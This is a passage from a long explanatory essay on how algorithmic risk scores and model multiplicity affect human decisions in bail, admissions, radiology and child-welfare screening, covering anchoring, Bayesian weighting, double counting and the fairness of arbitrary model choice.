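| Had it for every patient until today, when the hospital removed it | 66 |

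- The *immediate effect* is what the tool does on first use: 78 − 70, or +8.
- The *habituation effect* is what changes once the doctor is used to it: 74 − 78, or −4.
- The *global effect* is the difference between always having the tool and never having it: 74 − 70, or +4. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The *skilling effect* is what past use does to a doctor who no longer has the tool: 66 − 70, or −4. A negative value suggests that the doctor has lost some skill, and a positive one that the tool has taught the doctor something.

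A trial that measured only the overall effect would show a modest benefit, but not that the benefit had halved with use or that the doctors now performed worse without the tool than they used to.

These effects can also distort a trial in which the same decision-maker uses the tool for some cases and not for others. Suppose a doctor learns from the tool and applies the lesson to every patient. Before the trial, 70 in a hundred of the doctor's patients had good results. During the trial, 80 in a hundred do with the tool and 76 without it. Comparing the two groups would give a benefit of four patients per hundred, but the actual benefit of introducing the tool is ten.

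The bail trials could have this problem because the same judges decided cases with and without the assessment. Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected later ones in the Wisconsin data and found no effect, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect one.

Wang and Baiocchi propose to randomise decision-makers instead of cases. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop using it at different times. In simulations, this design removed the bias but made the estimates less precise. They haven't yet tried it on real decision-makers, and it assumes that the developer doesn't update the model during the trial.

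Their four effects all concern having a tool, but the same reasoning applies to algorithmic sensitivity. Officers who ignore the decile in their first year may come to trust it if it keeps matching their own judgments. A college could check for this by choosing at random between two models' scores over several years and estimating the sensitivity for each year.

### When influence was large or small

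Experimenters have tested a few conditions that might explain why people follow a number closely in one setting and barely at all in another, including how often they see it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 online workers to estimate how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release. Everyone first made an estimate alone. Some then saw the model's estimate for every defendant and could revise their own, while others saw it only for a random selection.

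Advice that always appeared had an average influence of 0.32, compared with 0.77 for advice that appeared at random times. People accepted the constant advice 31 per cent of the time and the random advice 68 per cent of the time. A further group saw the advice only when it was more accurate than their own first estimate, and its influence on them was 0.79. Showing the advice only some of the time seems to have increased its influence, whether those times were random or chosen for accuracy.

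An experiment with 177 junior lawyers tested whether a number's influence depends on people stopping to consider it. A heckler in a courtroom called for a high or a low sentence in a rape case. His demand affected the lawyers' sentences only if the experimenters had asked them to think about it briefly. Participants in the experiments with random demands also had to consider whether the demand was too high, too low or about right, which may have strengthened its effect.

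Professional experience seems to offer little protection against anchoring. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes trial judges, averaging more than 15 years' experience, who heard a sentencing demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Those who heard 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who heard 12. In the pooled studies of legal anchoring, the average *d* was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople, a difference that chance could explain. Englich adds that experienced judges felt more certain of their decisions than junior lawyers did, although the number had influenced both equally.

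The effect may also depend on the kind of number and the stakes. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports smaller effects when the number is on a different dimension from the judgment, and when there are incentives. A judge can simply impose the nine months demanded, but an admissions officer has to decide how much a decile of 9 should count. This difference could help explain why the decile had so little effect, though nobody has tested this in admissions.

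People may also follow a score less when they have plenty of other information, though this too is conjecture. The findings are consistent with it. Green and Chen's online participants saw a few facts about each defendant and didn't adjust their reliance to how well the model performed, whereas screeners with access to a family's history resisted some faulty scores. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the steps advisers at Georgia State University took to help students plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked. But these groups also differed in training and responsibility, and no one varied the information alone.

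Fear of blame could also make people more likely to follow a score. A natural experiment compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation, and lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges who follow the tool expect less criticism if the defendant is later arrested for a violent crime. An admissions officer who rejects a strong applicant doesn't face that kind of public failure, and so has less need of a score to justify the decision.

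## How far a careful decision-maker should follow a score

Experiments can show how much a score changes people's decisions, but not how much it should. A simple calculation shows that anyone who makes good use of a score will sometimes decide differently depending on which of two equally accurate models supplied it. The first version of the paper by Lee and colleagues implied that a good decision-maker wouldn't care which model was used, because the choice of model has nothing to do with the applicant.

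### The best weight in a simple case

Suppose applicants' merit has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and nobody can observe it directly. The reviewer's own rating of a file and the model's score each equal the applicant's merit plus a random error with a variance of 1. The two errors are unrelated.

Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of merit from this evidence. If merit and the errors all follow bell curves, the rule is to weight each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

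Weight on score = precision of score / (precision of prior + precision of reading + precision of score)

The prior is what the reviewer knows before opening the file, namely that applicants average 0 with a variance of 1. All three precisions are 1 here, so the score gets a weight of 1/3:

Best estimate = (0 + reading + score) / 3

Including the 0 pulls every estimate towards the middle of the pool. This is right because an unusually high reading or score is probably partly due to luck.

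Suppose an applicant's file gives a reading of 0.6, Model A's score is 1.8 and Model B's is 0.3. A gap of 1.5 is ordinary, since the difference between two such models' scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A reviewer would estimate the applicant's merit at 0.8 after seeing Model A's score, or at 0.3 after seeing Model B's. If the college admits everyone with an estimate above 0.5, it admits this applicant only if the reviewer sees Model A's score.

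Neither reviewer has made a mistake. Someone who sees only the 1.8 can't tell how much of it is merit and how much is error, so they have to respond to both or to neither. Ignoring the score would keep the choice of model from affecting the estimate, but would raise the estimate's average squared error from 0.33 to 0.50. Some sensitivity to the choice of model is unavoidable when using the score, and by a payoff-based standard like that of Guo and colleagues it isn't over-reliance.

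How much sensitivity is justified depends on how good the evidence is:

| Situation | Best weight on score | Effect of a 1.5-point gap on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Score and reading equally good | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Score less reliable (error variance of 4) | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Reading more reliable (error variance of 0.25) | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| No reading at all | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Sensible weighting may partly explain why the admissions experiment and the laboratory studies differ, because the officers had far more information.

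### Counting the same evidence twice

The weight of 1/3 is too high if the model and the reviewer use the same information, because their errors are then related. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) measure this overlap in information with an overlap coefficient, the share of the model's information that the person already has.

Two independent sources can together provide much stronger evidence than either alone. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, but flags from both mean an 83.1 per cent chance, provided the two are independent. If the AI system merely reproduced the doctor's conclusion, the chance after two flags would still be 6.5 per cent,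 and a doctor who took the second flag as confirmation would be badly wrong.

Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. The table applies their model to the college example, comparing reviewers who allow for the overlap with reviewers who still weight the score and the reading at 1/3 each, as if the two were independent.

| Overlap | Average squared error without score | With score, allowing for overlap | With score, ignoring overlap |
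|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

At 80 per cent overlap the score still contains some new information, and a reviewer who allowed for the overlap would benefit from it. In this example, a reviewer who ignores the overlap would do better without the score whenever the overlap is above 75 per cent.

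A more accurate model doesn't necessarily overlap less with what the person already knows. Amin and colleagues show that if a model improves by taking in more information at random from the same pool, the share of it that the person already knows stays roughly constant. That share would change if the model gained access to a new kind of record, or if reviewers started reading different parts of the file.

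In the admissions experiment, the score probably overlapped heavily with what officers could see themselves, because they read the same application forms that the models used. The models could add patterns from the university's decisions on thousands of earlier applications, but experienced staff already knew these well. If officers learned almost nothing new from the decile, careful use of it would have an effect close to zero. But the experiment didn't measure the overlap, so the officers may have been ignoring something useful.

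### Radiologists and the shared X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found double counting among professionals. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes also showing them an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They judged accuracy by the average opinion of five senior specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

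The AI system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between their estimates and the system's by 18 per cent, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the predicted probability of a condition was very low, and made the radiologists less accurate when it was in the middle of the range.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how the radiologists combined the two sources. It uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

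log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who combined the sources perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count the AI's prediction as evidence only to the extent that it added to their own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement. In the best-fitting version of the formula, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

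Together, these two mistakes can lead a radiologist to raise an estimate after seeing a lower one from the AI system. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 40 per cent, and the AI system puts it at 30 per cent. A radiologist who treats the AI system's estimate as separate evidence will become more worried, because 30 per cent is well above the usual rate. With the estimated weights, the formula gives a final answer of about 50 per cent. If both were responding to the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI system's estimate was a reason to stay at 40 per cent or go lower.

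These radiologists gave the AI system too little weight overall, and it still misled them in particular cases, so it is too simple to ask only whether people give a model too much weight or too little. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the system too little weight could not, by itself, have made the radiologists' decisions worse; the harm came from double counting.

Before the experiment, the radiologists had learned that the AI system used only the X-ray, and had seen its output for 50 example patients. They evidently still didn't know how to adjust for the overlap. The results varied between individuals, and 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the AI system's help.

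### Taking the score at face value

A reviewer can also give a score too much weight by forgetting that it contains error. In the college example, someone who treats the score as the applicant's true merit shifts their estimate by the full 1.5 points when the model changes. Their average squared error is 1, twice what it would be if they had never seen a score.

A reviewer who averages the reading and the score is not being cautious enough. The average squared error is 0.50, the same as a reviewer could achieve with the file alone. Because this reviewer forgets to pull the estimate towards the average of the pool, the score brings no benefit, and the choice of model now moves the estimate by 0.75 instead of 0.50. This mistake is easy to make with a decile, because a single whole number doesn't show how uncertain it is.

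### The same weight for every case

A weight that is right on average can be wrong for every individual. Suppose half the files contain a revealing letter, which reduces the variance of the reviewer's error to 0.25, and the other half are so thin that the variance rises to 4. The best weight on the score is 0.17 for the first group and 0.44 for the second. A reviewer who always gives a weight of 1/3 to both the score and their own reading of the file relies on the score too much when there is a revealing letter and too little when the file is thin. In both groups, the average squared error is 50 per cent higher than it needs to be.

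Measuring only the average effect of the score would not reveal this, because 1/3 is close to the average of the two correct weights. A researcher would have to estimate algorithmic sensitivity separately for thin and full files.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. The participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction a fixed weight when averaging it with their own, whether or not they knew anything extra. This raised their prediction errors by 20 to 61 per cent.

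Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, and a shop manager knows that a local festival will add 40. The manager guesses 150. Averaging the two predictions gives 125, although the festival makes 140 the better prediction. The following week there is no festival, the algorithm again predicts 100, and the manager guesses 80 for no particular reason. Averaging now gives 90, but the manager should have kept the algorithm's figure.

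In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which features the algorithm used, and this reduced errors by 25 per cent. Similar information didn't stop the radiologists from double counting, perhaps because their task was harder. A manager who learns that the algorithm doesn't account for festivals can add their effect, but a radiologist who learns that the AI system used the same X-ray still has to work out how much of its prediction is new information.

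A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of information it lacked. Errors fell by 34 per cent. For a college, however, this method can make decisions depend more on which model it bought, because the whole difference between two models carries over into the decision. If one algorithm predicts 100 and another 130, a manager who adds 40 for the festival gets 140 or 170, a gap of 30. A manager who averages each prediction with a guess of 150 gets 125 or 140, a gap of 15.

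### Showing more than one score

A college that knows its models disagree could show both scores, show a range, average the scores, or withhold them when they are far apart. The table uses the earlier example of the applicant whose file gave a reading of 0.6, and assumes a reviewer who always makes the best estimate from what is on the screen.

| What the reviewer sees | Best estimate of merit | Decision if the cut-off is 0.5 |
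|---|---|---|
| Model A's score (1.8) | 0.80 | Admit |
| Model B's score (0.3) | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Both scores, or their average (1.05) | 0.68 | Admit |
| No score | 0.30 | Refuse |

Showing this reviewer both scores is equivalent to showing their average, because the models are equally accurate. But a real reviewer who already likes an applicant might notice only the higher score. When the scores agree, real reviewers might also treat them as two independent opinions, which would again be double counting because the models probably learned from many of the same records.

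A range, such as "5 to 8", is a useful reminder that the score contains error, and it lets the reviewer give less weight to scores on which the models disagree. But it shows only the errors that differ between models. If two models make the same mistake, the range has no width, and the reviewer may trust the score more than before. If the college reports the highest and lowest scores, the width also depends on how many models it trains, since adding a model can widen the range but never narrow it.

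Lockfisch and colleagues recommend that a group of models for medical images withhold its prediction unless enough of the models agree, and leave the other cases to an expert. They report that this improves the accuracy and stability of the predictions the group does make. It can't catch every error, because all 50 of their models misdiagnosed some images in the same way. For a college, withholding scores also means discarding some information about the applicants on whom the models disagree, and the applicant in the table would lose their place as a result.

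### Averaging several models

Averaging looks like the obvious remedy, since independent errors partly cancel out. If *n* models each have an independent error with a variance of 1, the error in their average score has a variance of 1/*n*. But a more reliable score also deserves more weight. In the college example the best weight rises to *n*/(*n* + 2), and the variance in the reviewer's estimate that comes from the models' errors is:

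(*n*/(*n* + 2))² × 1/*n* = *n*/(*n* + 2)²

| Models averaged | Best weight on average score | Variance due to model error | Average squared error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.069 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Averaging two models makes the estimate more accurate but slightly increases its variance due to model error. The college would need five models to bring that variance below its level with one model. A reviewer who kept the weight at 1/3 with two models would halve the variance due to model error, to 0.056, but would have an average squared error of 0.28 instead of 0.25.

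These figures are for models with completely independent errors, which are unlikely when developers train the models on similar records. Suppose 60 per cent of the error variance is common to all the models and 40 per cent is specific to each. Averaging two models then reduces the variance from specific errors from 0.044 to 0.030, and averaging a large number removes nearly all of it. In this example, averaging two models increases that variance only if more than about 88 per cent of the error variance is specific to each model. So averaging probably makes decisions less arbitrary for most real pairs of models.

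However, as the average score becomes more reliable, the reviewer rightly gives it more weight, so the variance due to shared errors rises from 0.067 with one model to 0.124 with a very large number. An experiment that compared one large group of models with another would find almost no algorithmic sensitivity, even though a mistake common to all the models, such as underrating rural applicants, would affect decisions more than it did when the college used only one.

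### When nobody can measure merit

Calculating any of these weights requires knowing how large the errors are. A college has no record of true merit to compare the scores with, so it can't calculate that the right weight on a decile is 0.33 rather than 0.11.

A college can still learn something by comparing models. In the original example, with independent errors, the scores from Models A and B have a correlation of 0.5, because half the variance in each score comes from merit and half from the model's own error. The college could calculate that correlation without knowing anything about merit, and would then know that half the variance in either score was specific to the model. Even a reviewer with no other evidence should therefore move their estimate by at most half the gap between the scores, if the estimate and the score are on the same scale.

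This sets an upper limit on the score's weight but no lower limit. The half that the models agree on might reflect merit, or it might reflect something else that both learned from past decisions, such as a preference for the children of former students. If none of it reflects merit, the score deserves no weight. Training more models on the same records wouldn't help the college find out.

Even the upper limit is hard to apply to real decisions. Officers admit or refuse applicants without reporting an estimate of merit, and admission rates can change only slightly even when officers give the score heavy weight.

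The right weight also depends on what the reviewer means by merit. One officer might look for applicants who will get the best grades, while another looks for those who will benefit most from a place. The same score might predict grades with an error variance of 1 and benefit with an error variance of 4. If the officers' own readings are equally good, the first should give the score a weight of 0.33 and the second a weight of 0.11. The first would respond three times as strongly to a change of model, and a researcher couldn't call either response excessive without deciding which aim the college ought to have.

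## Whether arbitrary influence wrongs the person

A reviewer can give a score exactly the right weight and still refuse an applicant who would have got in had the college bought another model. Whether that applicant has a complaint is a moral question. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Two models are equally defensible for this person.
2. The difference between their scores is no reason to treat the person differently.
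3. The decision would have gone the other way had the reviewer seen the other score.
4. Institutions owe people decisions that don't turn on such differences.

If all four are true, the applicant can complain about how the college made its decision, even if neither admission nor refusal was the correct decision. If a judge decided a custody case by tossing a coin, the losing parent could object even if both homes would have suited the child equally well. Similarly, the applicant doesn't claim to have deserved the place, so the college can't answer the complaint by saying that it turned away many equally good applicants.

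Roth and colleagues' doubts apply to the first premise, since a court with enough records might be able to show which model was wrong. The second premise is only that the gap between the 8 and the 5 gives no reason. An 8 on its own is evidence about the applicant, so a reviewer may respond to it, and the reviewer can't see the gap. The argument can therefore succeed even if the reviewer did nothing wrong.

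The third premise is nearly impossible to prove for a particular person, because nobody sees what the officer would have decided after seeing the other score. Taken at face value, the estimate by Lee and colleagues implies that at least 60 of the 14,305 decisions in the disagreement set depended on which score officers saw. The true number could be zero, and no record would show which applicants were affected. An applicant could instead complain that the college exposed them to the risk of such a decision. But that complaint is weaker when the risk is small, and applicants run similar risks whenever a tired officer reads their file.

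Most of the philosophical dispute is about the fourth premise.

### Whether a single arbitrary decision is a wrong

Creel and Hellman reject the fourth premise. They consider what a rejected job applicant or borrower might mean by calling a decision arbitrary, and they find that arbitrariness itself is not the wrong in any of these senses.

The applicant might mean that the decision was unpredictable. People could plan more easily if employers were predictable, but they have a right to this only in special circumstances, such as when the employer has announced its criteria and the applicant has relied on them. The wrong is then closer to a broken promise.

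The applicant might instead mean that no rule constrained the decision. But a model is a rule, and it normally gives the same output for the same input.

An applicant who calls a decision arbitrary most plausibly means that there was no good reason for it. If a good reason must serve the public or the applicant, the employer has a duty to serve them and wrongs them by failing in it. If it need only serve the employer, the applicant is claiming that the employer owes it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. On their view, an employer who hires only people who enjoy puns may be foolish, but doesn't wrong anyone just by doing so.

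They give a similar answer to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose a company wants the best widget makers, and its software selects a short woman but passes over an equally skilled tall man. The software is worse at its job than it could be, which again is mainly the company's problem. The principle can also mean applying the same rule to everyone. A college that uses Model A for everyone does this, because two identical files would get identical scores. The college's choice of rule is arbitrary, but it applies the rule consistently.

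The best reply uses an exception that Creel and Hellman allow for cases where people have some other right to a non-arbitrary decision. Their examples come from hiring and lending, where an applicant usually has no right to the job or the loan. But a defendant awaiting trial has a claim to liberty, and a court can't justify overriding it by which model it happened to buy. A family has a similar claim against needless investigation. *Systemizing Multiplicity* adds that decisions in law and medicine are typically singular, with high stakes and no equivalent alternative.

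Colleges are a harder case. If a college tells applicants that experienced staff will judge them on their whole file, someone who spent months on an application could say the college broke its word by letting the choice of model decide the outcome. Creel and Hellman are unsure whether relying on an announcement is usually enough to bind an employer. If a private college has promised nothing, their objection is difficult to answer.

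### When everyone uses the same model

Creel and Hellman's concern is that one system could shut the same people out of a whole sector. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) report in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools, HireVue.

Suppose five employers each have a 40 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If all five use the same model and follow it, the chance is 40 per cent. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, but all five now wrongly reject the same people. Jain and colleagues measure this with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects.

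Creel and Hellman think that exclusion on this scale needs a justification whether or not the model is arbitrary. An arbitrary model provides none, and although an accurate one at least serves the employers' interests, that may not be enough to justify the exclusion. They would therefore rather make employers' decisions less uniform than try to remove every arbitrary feature from a model. Having more suppliers might not help, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

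One remedy they favour is to pick a model at random for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and an equally accurate model finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If five employers each toss a coin to choose between the two models, his chance of being rejected by all five falls to 1 in 32, and Alice's rises from zero to 1 in 32.

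By this reasoning, a college with its own model does little wrong to the applicants it rejects, since they can try colleges that use a different model or none. But an institution is sometimes the only one in its sector. A family in Allegheny County can't ask another agency to screen a report about them, so a model that overestimates their risk affects them every time someone makes a report. The objection is therefore a much better defense of a private college than of a public body with no competitors.

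### Letting chance decide

If a decision has no single right answer, there may be nothing wrong with leaving it to chance. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which is selecting for a reason, from picking, which is selecting without a reason to prefer any of the options. A shopper who takes one of several identical tins of soup is picking, and nobody would call that irrational. A college with one place left and two equally good applicants has to pick too.

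Choosing arbitrarily between applicants differs from choosing between tins because a rejected applicant loses something. In the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, as Jain and colleagues explain it, a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they get it, for example because of need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser a "surrogate satisfaction", because they had a chance of getting the kidney.

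Broome extends this to unequal claims. If one patient has a 51 per cent chance of surviving with the kidney and another has 49 per cent, he thinks it unfair for such a small difference to leave the second with no chance of getting it. He proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim, which here might give them 51 and 49 per cent chances of getting the kidney. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than the other. If the figures were 99 and 1 per cent, the second patient would still win one time in a hundred.

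Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. A programme with 100 places could give 50 to the people with the strongest claims and draw lots among the next 100 people for the other 50. They also suggest using disagreement between models to decide who enters the draw. Anyone selected by every model gets a place, and anyone selected by only some gets a chance that depends on how many models selected them.

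One test of a partial lottery used Swiss records of unemployed people and an imagined assistance programme with places for a quarter of them. The programme aimed to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. With one type of model, the method allocated about a third of the places by lottery among 15 per cent of the people. This gave more people a chance and, at least in this case, barely reduced the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed that long, from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent.

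Fair lotteries show that the fourth premise is too strong. The number on a ticket is no reason to treat anyone differently, yet people who lose a fair draw have no grounds for complaint. The premise needs an exception for chance that is part of a fair procedure.

An undisclosed difference between two models' scores doesn't fit that exception well. A college that buys Model A and uses it for everyone never holds a lottery. Even if it had picked the model by tossing a coin, one toss would have settled thousands of cases. Applicants' chances would also have depended on the models' errors rather than on the applicants' claims. An applicant from a rural school that most models underrate would have had a worse chance than an equally good applicant from the city.

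The experiment by Lee and colleagues was closer to a lottery because they randomised separately for each applicant. But one applicant's two scores might be 8 and 9 while an equally good applicant's were 3 and 4, so a fair draw between each applicant's own scores wasn't necessarily fair between applicants.

People who lose an open lottery know that they didn't lose for lack of merit, but a rejected applicant who has never heard of the model may conclude that they weren't good enough.

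Lotteries are also unsuitable for some decisions. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court must assess each defendant separately rather than compare defendants' claims. Release on bail isn't a scarce good, so a court can't defend an arbitrary detention by saying that somebody had to be detained.

### Human reviewers are inconsistent too

Without a score, the decision on an application may depend on which officer reads the file. Jain and colleagues cite research showing that judges often disagree with each other about the same case and with their own past decisions in similar cases. A common score might make decisions less arbitrary overall, even though it adds a new source of arbitrary variation.

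The simple model of a careful reviewer shows when this would happen. Applicants' merit again has a variance of 1, and the officer's errors are unrelated to the model's. The table shows how much of the variance in the officer's best estimate comes from each kind of error.

| Evidence | From officer's error | From model's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file, no score | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
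| Ordinary file and equally reliable score | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Thin file (error variance of 4), no score | 0.16 | – | 0.16 |
| Thin file and equally unreliable score | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With an ordinary file, the score slightly reduces the total arbitrary influence on the estimate and more than halves the part that depends on the officer. With a thin file, the total rises. An officer with little to go on keeps every estimate near the average of the pool, so their errors have little effect. Adding the score, a second weak source, leads them to move further from the average. The score makes the estimates more accurate in both cases, but it makes them less arbitrary only when the file is ordinary.

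The total also doesn't show who bears the errors. If an admissions officer at one college misjudges an applicant, a different officer will judge that applicant at the next college. But if both colleges use the same model, the applicant faces the same error at both.

Human inconsistency isn't a fair lottery either, because social biases often concentrate bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups, as Jain and colleagues point out. The evidence Lee and colleagues review is mixed. Albright found that judges in Kentucky overrode a recommended default to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Cheng and colleagues found that call screeners in Allegheny County reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward, from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent with the screeners' judgement.

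The comparison with people helps an institution decide whether to use a score, but it doesn't fully answer the rejected applicant's complaint. If a careless officer would also have wronged the applicant, the college has a problem with both its officers and its use of the score. The comparison does show that nobody can owe people decisions free of all arbitrariness, because no method of selection would meet that standard. A more reasonable demand is that institutions remove the arbitrariness they can find and reduce with reasonable effort. That demand may be stricter for models than for people, because a second officer would take months to read 19,545 files, whereas a second model can score them quickly and let the college see where the two models disagree.

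### What lay people think

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked people in the United States whether disagreement between equally good models made a system unfair. They first had 199 people rate possible scenarios for how much was at stake and how uncertain the right answer was, then chose eight, including detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits and giving airline passengers free upgrades.

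For the main survey, the researchers recruited 358 respondents online and taught them about multiplicity using two models that each misidentified a different picture of a cat or dog. Each respondent then read about one scenario and answered four questions on seven-point scales, two about whether the system would make good and fair decisions and two about whether using it was appropriate. Respondents answered the same questions again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often as the first but sometimes disagreed with the first.

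Their overall ratings didn't change significantly (p = 0.70). Ratings of the decisions fell by 0.12 points on average, and ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but both changes were very small on a seven-point scale, and the researchers hadn't predicted this difference.

Respondents cared much more about what should happen when the models disagreed. Meyer and colleagues offered them pairs of remedies and recorded how often they chose each. If respondents had chosen at random, each remedy would have been picked about 50 per cent of the time. The paper states the highest and lowest percentages, and the others can be calculated from the differences it reports.

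| What to do when the models disagree | Chosen when offered |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its output | about 60% |
| Give the person the outcome they would want | about 58% |
| Use the original model | about 42% |
| Give the person the outcome they wouldn't want | about 33% |
| Decide at random | 28% |

Before seeing these options, respondents described in their own words how to settle a disagreement. Of the 358 respondents, 244 suggested a human decision and only ten suggested chance, five of them for airline upgrades. Random decisions were also more popular for rewards than for punishments, by 11 percentage points, which fits the view that lotteries are for sharing out scarce goods.

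Defenders of lotteries should take this result seriously, but it doesn't refute them. Respondents may have assumed that a better model could always find the right answer, which would make a lottery look careless. Many may also have trusted human experts because the scenarios described the AI as working well if it agreed with those experts.

The survey is weaker evidence about whether a rejected person has a complaint, because respondents judged imaginary systems and nobody told them that the other model would have changed their own outcome. Meyer and colleagues expect that telling them this would have lowered the fairness ratings. They also considered a scenario about college admissions but dropped it because people in the first survey found it unclear or unrealistic.

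The most popular remedy is already in place wherever an officer or judge makes the final decision. It resolves the disagreement only if that person doesn't just follow whichever score they see. The survey didn't cover what respondents would think of an expert who had seen only one of the two models' scores.

### Three possible faults

When a different model would have led to a different decision, up to three things may have gone wrong, and different people would be responsible for each.

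One possible fault is the weight the reviewer gives the score. An officer who sees a 5 and refuses a strong applicant without reading the letters has given the score more weight than the evidence supports. But if the officer reads everything and lets the 5 settle a close case, they may have done nothing wrong, even if an 8 would have settled it the other way. A rejected applicant who blames the officer in that case is blaming the wrong party.

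The institution may also be at fault for choosing a single model. Picking between two equally good models is not irrational, but the institution, unlike the officer, can find out which applicants the choice affects. If it never checks, or if it knows that two models place an applicant several deciles apart and still shows the officer one score as if it were settled, it leaves in place arbitrariness that it could have reduced, for example by arranging a second reading without a score.

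Lenders have an additional reason to check whether equally accurate models disagree about an applicant. US credit law requires lenders to justify refusing a loan. Black and colleagues, cited by Meyer and colleagues, argue that this is harder if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, because the lender must also explain why it needed to use the model that didn't.

The third possible fault is failing to tell the person that a model was involved, which can wrong them even if the score didn't affect the decision. If a college promised that only people would assess the file, the applicant can fairly complain that it broke its promise, even if every officer ignored the decile. Creel and Hellman list practical reasons for giving explanations: they help to expose improper grounds such as race, show people what they could improve, and let them correct mistakes in their records. An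 applicant who doesn't know about the model can't get these benefits for its part in the decision.

Telling people doesn't correct the other faults, just as the judge in the custody case couldn't make the coin toss acceptable by announcing it. Telling every applicant that another model would have scored them differently wouldn't help much either. That was true of most applicants in the admissions experiment, but for nearly all of them it probably made no difference to the decision. It would be more useful to tell applicants in advance that officers see a score, what the model learned from and how often a similar model disagrees, and to let rejected applicants request a new reading by someone who hasn't seen the score.
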